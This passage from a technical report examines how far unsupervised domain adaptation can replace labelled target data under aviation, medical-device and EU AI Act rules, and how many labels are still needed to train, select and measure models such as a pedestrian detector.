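If an approach to airport B scores 0.6 against one recorded approach, 0.5 against another and almost 0 against the rest, the combined score is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the approach counts as inside the domain that the old data cover. The calculation needs no image labels, but it includes only the conditions someone chose to record. Altitude and visibility, for example, would not show that airport B has a straight road beside the runway that looks like a second runway.

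### How EASA might classify adaptation

EASA's chapter on learning assurance does not name unsupervised domain adaptation, so an applicant would have to fit it into an existing category. Despite its name, adaptation does not fit "unsupervised learning", which means training without any labels, because it uses labelled source data. EASA requires a labelled test set even for unsupervised learning. For now, it also restricts models trained without labels to components of low criticality (level D, on a scale where A is the most critical), partly because their performance on new data is harder to guarantee.

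Transfer learning, by which EASA means retraining an existing model on additional data for a new or adapted task, is a closer match. EASA applies nearly all the usual objectives to it, including those on labelling and testing. If the manufacturer instead bought an adapted model from another company, it could rely on the seller's documents for much of the training evidence and would need to assemble only a test set. Even this route, the least demanding one, requires the test data to be labelled.

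Pseudo-labels could be acceptable for training, because EASA allows automated annotation if the labels meet the quality requirements. Test-time adaptation is not currently acceptable, because EASA does not approve systems that keep learning in operation.

### What unlabelled data can show in aviation

Unlabelled video from airport B can help the manufacturer show that its test set is representative. For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the test set with actual operations. EASA warns that these tests may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

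A 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing machine learning for aircraft, described a distribution discriminator, a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended setting. It should give high values for data from that setting and low values for other data, and engineers can check this without labels. It resembles the classifier that DEV uses to tell source from target. The discriminator could show that images from airport A differ from those from airport B, but not how many errors the difference causes.

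MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications, studied further methods, such as measuring how similar the samples in two data sets are. It concluded that judging completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, extensive work by experts.

One way to assess completeness is to divide the operating conditions into cells and count the samples in each. EASA also asks that performance tests cover all pairs of operating parameters. The 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example contain only 183 different pairs of levels, and each sign covers 15 of them. Testing every pair with 299 signs would take about 5,000 well-chosen signs, while testing every combination with 299 signs would take more than half a million. However, testing only pairs could miss a failure caused by three conditions together, such as rain, glare and a partly hidden sign.

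### Why theory does not replace the test

EASA also asks applicants for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform in operation than in development. One classical bound is

gap < √((d × ln(2n / d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training samples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If d is one million, which is modest for a neural network, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point takes more than 120 billion training samples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large.

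A separate test set gives a usable bound on the error rate that does not depend on the network's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent labelled samples are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Fewer are enough if the error rate is very low. Both calculations assume that the samples come from the same distribution as the data in operation, so testing on 15,000 labelled images from airport A does not bound the error rate at airport B without further argument.

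In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed a principle for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This principle would favour adaptation as a training method over label-free estimates of accuracy. Engineers can test an adapted model on labelled data, so they need not prove that adaptation always works. If a label-free estimate replaced that test, nothing would verify the estimate, so its developers would have to show that the estimator is reliable.

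### Aviation rules still in preparation

In November 2025, EASA took a first step towards binding rules with its proposal NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. According to EASA's description in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to ensure that all three data sets accurately represent operating conditions, keep the sets independent and provide "labelling where necessary". That phrase could exempt some training data, but it is unlikely to exempt the test set, given EASA's earlier guidance. Systems would still not be allowed to learn during operation, and developers would make updates through a controlled change process. A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to existing aviation regulations.

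EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper. Issue 3 extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324 / ARP6983. EASA expects their work to refine the methods for meeting its data requirements. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work gives no completion date for the standard.

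### Medical devices and the patients they are for

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain in their submissions how their data represent the intended patients, how they kept test data independent of development data, and how they established the reference standard. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to justify its alternative.

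The reference standard is the best available determination of whether each patient has the condition, and it plays the part that labels play in driving. It might be a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several radiologists. Its quality limits what a test can show. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 3% of patients and the reference standard is wrong about another 5%, with the two kinds of mistake independent. The model will disagree with the reference standard on

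0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 7.7%

of patients, so it will look more than twice as inaccurate as it is. If the model learned from the same radiologists and shares their mistakes, it will instead look better than it is.

Regulators in other countries take a similar view. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients, keeping test sets independent of training sets, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025.

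Data from several clinical sites help a manufacturer meet these expectations, because a single hospital may have one type of scanner and an unusual mix of patients. Data from abroad need extra justification. For the riskiest devices, US regulations allow approval based only on foreign clinical data if the data apply to the US population and medical practice, among other conditions.

These rules define the place of use more broadly than adaptation researchers do. A manufacturer's data must represent the device's intended patients, but the manufacturer need not test the device at every hospital that buys it. A hospital may therefore install an approved model that nobody has tested on its patients. This is the best regulatory precedent for doing without labels from each place of use, but it requires labelled data from other places that represent the intended patients, and every hospital must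 receive the model that the manufacturer tested.

### A model re-adapted at each hospital

Adapting the model separately at each hospital removes the second of those supports. US law may allow such adaptation through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, covers both changes that apply to every device and local changes for a particular clinical site.

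A plan has three parts. For a chest X-ray model that adapts to each hospital's unlabelled images, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications would state what may change (the network's parameters) and what may not (the disease it detects and the patients it is for).
2. The modification protocol would specify how the manufacturer collects images, retrains the model, evaluates each new version and releases or withdraws it. It would include acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
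3. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the protocol controls the risks.

Evaluation is the hard part. Suppose the plan requires each version to detect at least 90% of patients with pneumonia. The manufacturer could retest every version on one central set of labelled X-rays. This would show whether adaptation had damaged performance on those patients, but not whether the model works at the hospital to which it has just adapted. Showing 90% detection there with 95% confidence would require X-rays from at least 29 local patients known to have pneumonia, even if the model missed none of them.

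The manufacturer could instead propose a label-free acceptance criterion, but it would have to convince the FDA that the criterion reliably rejects bad versions. Entropy often failed to do this in the medical imaging experiments by Xiong and colleagues. A more defensible plan would use label-free checks to reject suspicious versions early, then test the remaining ones on local patients.

### The European Union's AI Act

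The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

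Developers could try to meet the geographical requirement without collecting labels from the setting, for example by showing that data from a similar place have the same relevant features. Article 42 offers a more certain route, because a system is presumed to meet the requirement if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. Unlabelled local images could meet only the training part of that condition.

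Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and developers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy. It does not expressly prohibit estimating accuracy without labels, but a developer that declared such an estimate would have to defend a figure that could be several points too high. If a system keeps learning after sale, Article 15 also requires its developer to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Self-training on pseudo-labels during use could create such a loop.

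These articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which Article 2(2) leaves largely to their own regulators under older laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA gives this obligation as the reason for its 2025 proposal. The company's pedestrian detector would therefore be subject to requirements like Article 10's only through future vehicle rules.

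The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies directly to many AI-based medical devices, alongside the medical-device regulations. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating these devices more like cars and aircraft.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

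Technical standards may settle some of what Article 10 leaves open, because following an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard creates a presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies have been drafting such a standard for data sets. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2025) describes how existing standards and regulations relate to each other and covers the properties data need for unbiased evaluation and testing. It is a technical report, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

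The table compares the main documents. "Adaptation" here means unsupervised domain adaptation or a related form of retraining.

| Rules | Binding? | Labelled test data from the setting of use | Synthetic data | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | No | Expected, including for a new airport | Can complement real test data | Method not named in the learning-assurance chapter; learning during operation not accepted |
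| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices and change plans | No, but the law behind change plans is | Expected to represent the intended patients, not every hospital | Judged case by case | Change plans can cover local modifications |
| Good machine learning practice (2021) | No | Expected to represent the intended patients | Not mentioned | Method not named; developers should manage the risks of retraining |
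| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk requirements from 2027 and 2028; cars and aircraft only indirectly | Data must reflect the setting as far as the purpose requires; labels not explicitly required | An option to try before using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Method not named; extra requirements for systems that keep learning |

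## How many target labels are still needed, and where can they come from?

Regulators generally expect some labelled data that reflect the setting of use, but they seldom say how much. How many labels the company needs from city B depends on whether it wants to train the detector, choose among candidates or measure the performance of the one it installs.

### Training with a sixteenth of the labels

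Englert and colleagues tested what a few target labels add to adaptation. They trained source-only and adapted models as in their main comparison, then trained each further on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. In this second stage, the adapted models also kept learning from the unlabelled images. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Labelled source data | Adaptation | No target labels | 186 target labels | All 2,975 target labels |
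|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic datasets | No | 79.7 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Three synthetic datasets | Yes | 81.5 | 85.1 | not tested |
| Three real datasets | No | 83.0 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| Three real datasets | Yes | 82.7 | 84.7 | not tested |

With either kind of source data, adaptation plus 186 target labels matched training on all the target labels. The labels contributed more than the adaptation. Starting from synthetic data, the model scored 83.0 with the 186 labels and no adaptation, and 81.5 with adaptation and no target labels. Each score comes from a single run.

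At 1.5 hours per image, the time Cityscapes annotators needed, labelling 186 images takes about 280 hours and labelling all 2,975 takes about 4,460. Adaptation therefore saves a company in this position some 4,200 hours of work. But Englert and colleagues could only establish this by testing their models on 500 other labelled images. Labelling those would take about 750 hours at the same rate, more than labelling the 186 images used for training.

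Training on labels from one place can also make a model worse elsewhere. After the unadapted model trained on real data was trained further on the 186 Cityscapes images, its score on the varied scenes of WildDash2 fell from 73.9 to 71.7. The adapted model's score fell less, from 74.7 to 73.8. If the company wants to use one detector in both cities, it should keep some city A images in the second stage.

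Some places remain difficult even with local labels. *CFC26* (Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues, 2026) tested fish counters trained on sonar video from several rivers, with and without labelled video from the test river. At the Mad River in California, local labels reduced the total counting error from 80% to 33% of the true number of crossings. At the Eel River, the error was still 80% with local labels, probably because the fish there are small and far from the sensor. Each result comes from one training run.

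### Choosing a model with a few labels

Xiong and colleagues also tried labelling a small part of each target dataset and selecting the checkpoint that was most accurate on it, instead of using their unreliable validators. The smallest labelled sets, five brain scans or 1% of the images in the chest and eye datasets, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%. The largest, 25 scans or 5% of the images, gave 79.5%. The best validator for each transfer averaged 78.2%, and the oracle averaged 84.5%.

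DEV-N, a reasonable choice for a hospital that had to pick one validator in advance, averaged 74.2%, slightly worse than the result with even the smallest number of target labels.

The benefit came from the larger datasets. On the six chest and eye transfers, the largest budget averaged 75.3%, 3 points more than the best validators. On the five brain-scan transfers, it averaged 84.6%, slightly less than the best validators' 85.2%. Twenty-five scans are too few to rank some 1,500 checkpoints reliably, because the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of 8 points for a model that is right 80% of the time. With five scans there are only six possible scores, so hundreds of checkpoints can tie for first place. A budget that sounds small as a percentage can also be many images. Xiong and colleagues point out that 1% of their largest chest dataset is over 260 X-rays, so 5% would be more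 than 1,300.

The 79.5% is probably a little too high, because the images used to choose the model also counted towards its final score. In the brain-scan transfers, up to 25 of about 100 test scans were used for both. If the chosen model did 8 points better on those 25 by luck, its reported accuracy would rise by 2 points.

Labels go further when an algorithm decides which images people should label. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, introduced a method called CODA that works as follows:

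1. CODA combines the predictions of all the candidate models into a provisional label for each image. It uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another.
2. From these estimates it calculates the probability that each model is the best.
3. It finds the image whose true label would, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and a person labels that image.
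4. It updates its estimates and returns to the second step.

The researchers tested CODA on 26 tasks. Twelve were transfers between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, each with 200 checkpoints from ten adaptation methods. Across all 26 tasks, more than half the time CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and more than 80% of the time it needed fewer than 100. It beat all five rival methods on nine of the twelve transfers. In the transfer from paintings to photographs, the model it chose averaged 0.02 points below the best over the first 100 labels, compared with 3.6 points when people labelled random images.

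CODA can also do worse than random labelling. On tumour images, the model it chose averaged 2.9 points below the best one, compared with 1.8 points for random labelling. On one language task it chose a model that gave every sentence the same answer, and the average gap was 22 points. The researchers traced that failure to uneven classes combined with biased models, though CODA coped well with uneven classes in wildlife photographs. Street images also have uneven classes, because pedestrians are scarce in them, and CODA so far handles only classification. The company should therefore test any such method on city A before relying on it.

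### Measuring the error rate with fewer labels

If the company labels 400 random crops from city B and the detector is wrong on 40 of them, the estimated error rate is 10%. The variance of a single result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard error is √(0.09 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to make such an estimate more precise with cheap predictions. The company could build an automatic checker, perhaps a large model that is too slow to run in a car, and have it judge whether the detector was right about each crop. Let f be 1 if the checker reports an error and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if a human label shows an error and 0 if not. Then

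estimated error rate = average of f over the unlabelled crops + average of (Y − f) over the labelled crops

The second term corrects the checker's bias. Suppose the checker reports errors on 8% of 40,000 unlabelled crops. On the 400 labelled ones, it misses 11 of the 40 real errors and raises one false alarm, so the correction is (11 − 1) / 400, or 2.5%. The estimate is 10.5%. Its standard error is

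√(variance of (Y − f) / 400 + variance of f / 40,000)

The residual variance (the variance of Y − f) is about 0.03 here, and the variance of f is about 0.07. The standard error falls from 1.5 points to about 0.9. To get the same precision from human labels alone, the company would need nearly 1,200.

The basic method requires that the labelled and unlabelled crops be random samples of the same driving, and that the checker has not learned from either set. If the company adapted the checker to the 40,000 unlabelled crops but not to the 400 labelled ones, the checker might behave differently on the two sets, which would make the correction invalid.

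The saving depends on how well the checker's reports (f) match the real errors (Y). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a simple planning measure, the squared correlation between f and Y, which is the share of the variance in Y that f explains. In the example, this share is about two thirds. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance, so it could save at most about a quarter of the labels.

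An inaccurate checker can make the estimate less precise than labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the checker's predictions according to their quality, and claims that its confidence intervals always improve on those from labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes this for small samples. In the simple case it analyses, this weighting helps only above a minimum number of labels, and does worse than labels alone if the predictions are unrelated to the truth.

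### Why rare failures still need many labels

The correction can only include mistakes that appear in the labelled sample. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and the checker flags half of those misses and raises no false alarms. If the company labels 299 pedestrians, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains none of the misses that the checker fails to flag. In that case the correction is zero and the estimated miss rate is about 0.5%. With 40,000 unlabelled pedestrians, the formula gives a standard error of only 0.04 points, so a detector right at the limit would appear to be well within it.

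The zero-failure bound from the safety argument also applies to the correction. If the checker makes no mistakes on 299 labelled pedestrians, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data, and that engineers have to quantify the remaining uncertainty.

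Active testing makes failures more common in the sample by labelling more of the images on which the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose a tenth of city B's crops are dark and the detector is wrong on 30% of these, but on only 2% of the others. Its true error rate is 4.8%. If the company labels 50 dark crops and 50 others, it will find about 16 errors. A plain average would give 16%, more than three times the true rate. *Active Testing* (2021) reports this kind of overestimate in its experiments when nothing corrects for the choice of images. The remedy is to weight each group by its real share:

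0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

The standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for 100 random crops. A plain average of random labels is already unbiased, so the corrected method's only possible advantage is lower variance, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out. That advantage depends on guessing well where the errors are. An image with a tenth of the average chance of selection counts ten times, so one unexpected miss there can change the estimate sharply.

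In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. They use predictions of the model's errors to reduce the variance, and concentrate the human labels where those predictions are likely to be wrong. In their tests on image classification and tables of numbers, the combination reached the intended reliability with substantially fewer labels than existing methods.

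Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, go further by updating the predictor after each new label. They give every remaining item some chance of selection, which matters for safety because otherwise nobody would check the images that the predictor wrongly rates as easy. Their first formula sometimes underestimated the variance, making the intervals too narrow, so they added a correction. In some of their comparisons, simpler methods such as random sampling did better. For an assurance case, a random sample within each driving condition may be the better choice, since an assessor can check it easily.

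### Dividing city B's labels

Labels used to choose a detector cannot also give an unbiased score for it. Suppose 20 candidate detectors each miss 2% of pedestrians, twice the limit, and the company tests them all on the same 300 people. If the detectors make independent errors, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them misses two people or fewer. The company would then install a detector with a measured miss rate below 0.7% and a true miss rate of 2%.

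Labels collected by CODA are even less suitable for a final score. CODA selects images on which the models disagree, because an image that they all get wrong does not help to choose between them. A final score has to count those shared errors, since they can endanger pedestrians. CODA's experiments also used the same images to choose and score models, which is enough for comparing selection methods but not for a safety claim.

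The company should therefore divide its recorded drives before it adapts anything, as in this example. The hours in the first two rows assume Cityscapes-style pixel labels, and bounding boxes would take less time. The last row uses the earlier test that a good detector would usually pass, and assumes that an annotator needs five minutes per pedestrian to find the person in the video and check whether the detector reacted in time.

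| Use | Drives | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting and training | 250 | 186 images | 279 |
| Choosing | 50 | 100 images | 150 |
| Measuring | 300 | 3,130 pedestrians | 261 |

The total is 690 hours, less than a sixth of the time needed to label a training set the size of Cityscapes. If the company has to test four driving conditions separately, measurement alone takes over 1,000 hours.

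The number of drives matters as well. If results for pedestrians from the same drive have a correlation of only 0.01, 3,130 pedestrians from 30 drives give about as much information as 1,540 independent ones. Spreading the same number over 300 drives raises that to about 2,860 without any more labelling.

### Cheaper sources of ground truth

Some of these labels could come from machines or existing records instead of annotators. But if those labels contain the same mistakes as the detector's output, the score will not count those mistakes.

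An **offline automatic labeller** can use a larger model than the detector in the car, take as long as it needs and use later frames. When a person steps out from behind a van, it can go back and label them in the earlier frames where they were half hidden. But it works from the same camera images, and if it also uses the same foundation model or was trained on the same city A labels, it may miss the same people. The roadside sensors in the simulated-town experiment are more independent because they view the street from another position.

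Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness or an unusual coat affects it less than it affects a camera, but the two still share some failures. In the earlier example of difficult encounters, each system misses about 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and both miss the same 25. If the company treats lidar detections as the truth, it finds only 75 of the camera's 100 misses and calculates a miss rate of 0.76% instead of about 1%. More seriously, it finds none of the 25 cases in which both systems miss the pedestrian. To count those, annotators need another source, such as later frames or a fixed roadside camera.

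A surveyed **map** has errors that are largely unrelated to the camera's, and it can show whether the car missed a stop sign. It contains no pedestrians, so it can't show whether the car missed one, but it can help identify false alarms. A "pedestrian" detected in the same place on every drive is probably a statue or a shop mannequin. Maps become outdated when the city moves a sign.

**Human drivers** can reveal misses while they collect video. If the detector runs in the background and detects no one when a driver brakes, it may have missed a person. Like a safety driver's interventions, these events are better for finding failures than for counting them. The driver's judgement does not depend on the detector, but glare and darkness can hide a person from both.

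Human labels contain errors too. When Van Horn and colleagues had part of an older fish dataset relabelled, the annotators found 55.1% more fish tracks. If the new labels are complete, the old ones left out more than a third of the tracks. Scoring against the old labels would not have penalised a model for missing the same fish, and would have counted false alarms against a model that found them. Their improved procedure gives annotators a second view of the recording, in which each fish leaves a visible trail over time. Showing the company's annotators the lidar data and later frames would serve the same purpose.

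Automatic sources are safest as the checker in prediction-powered inference. The company could use lidar to check all 40,000 crops and have people label a random 400 using every available view. The human labels would correct lidar's bias, including the misses it shares with the camera, as long as enough of those misses appeared in the sample. Shared mistakes would then make the estimate less precise, but not systematically too low.

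### When labels cannot be had

Rare weather is the usual reason given for relying on adaptation alone. Englert and colleagues accept that enough real examples of unusual situations are still hard to collect. They would prefer a company to record video when convenient, without waiting for snow or hail, and let the model learn about such conditions from its pre-training and source data. They see adaptation as a fallback for when the target differs greatly from the source and has no labels.

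In most such cases the company lacks the images as well as the labels. If it has never driven through snow in city B, it has no snowy video to adapt to. If it has the video, it can label some of it. Even at the 3.3 hours per image that the bad-weather dataset ACDC required, labelling 50 snowy images would take only 165 hours.

Labelled images of snow from other cities, staged encounters on a test track and artificial snow added to labelled images can all provide some evidence, but none of them shows the people of city B in real snow. If one pedestrian encounter in 50 happens in snow and the miss rate in snow is unknown, those encounters alone could bring the overall miss rate to 2%, twice the limit. The company can avoid this by keeping the car off the road when it snows, and can collect the missing images on manually driven trips in snow.

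A hospital may need to use a model before it can get labels. At the start of an outbreak of a new lung disease, it could have thousands of X-rays and no reliable test to show which patients are infected. An adapted model might then be the best available, and it could be reasonable to use it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital would still not know how many infected patients the model misses, so a doctor should also examine the patients it ranks as low risk until there are confirmed diagnoses to test the model against.
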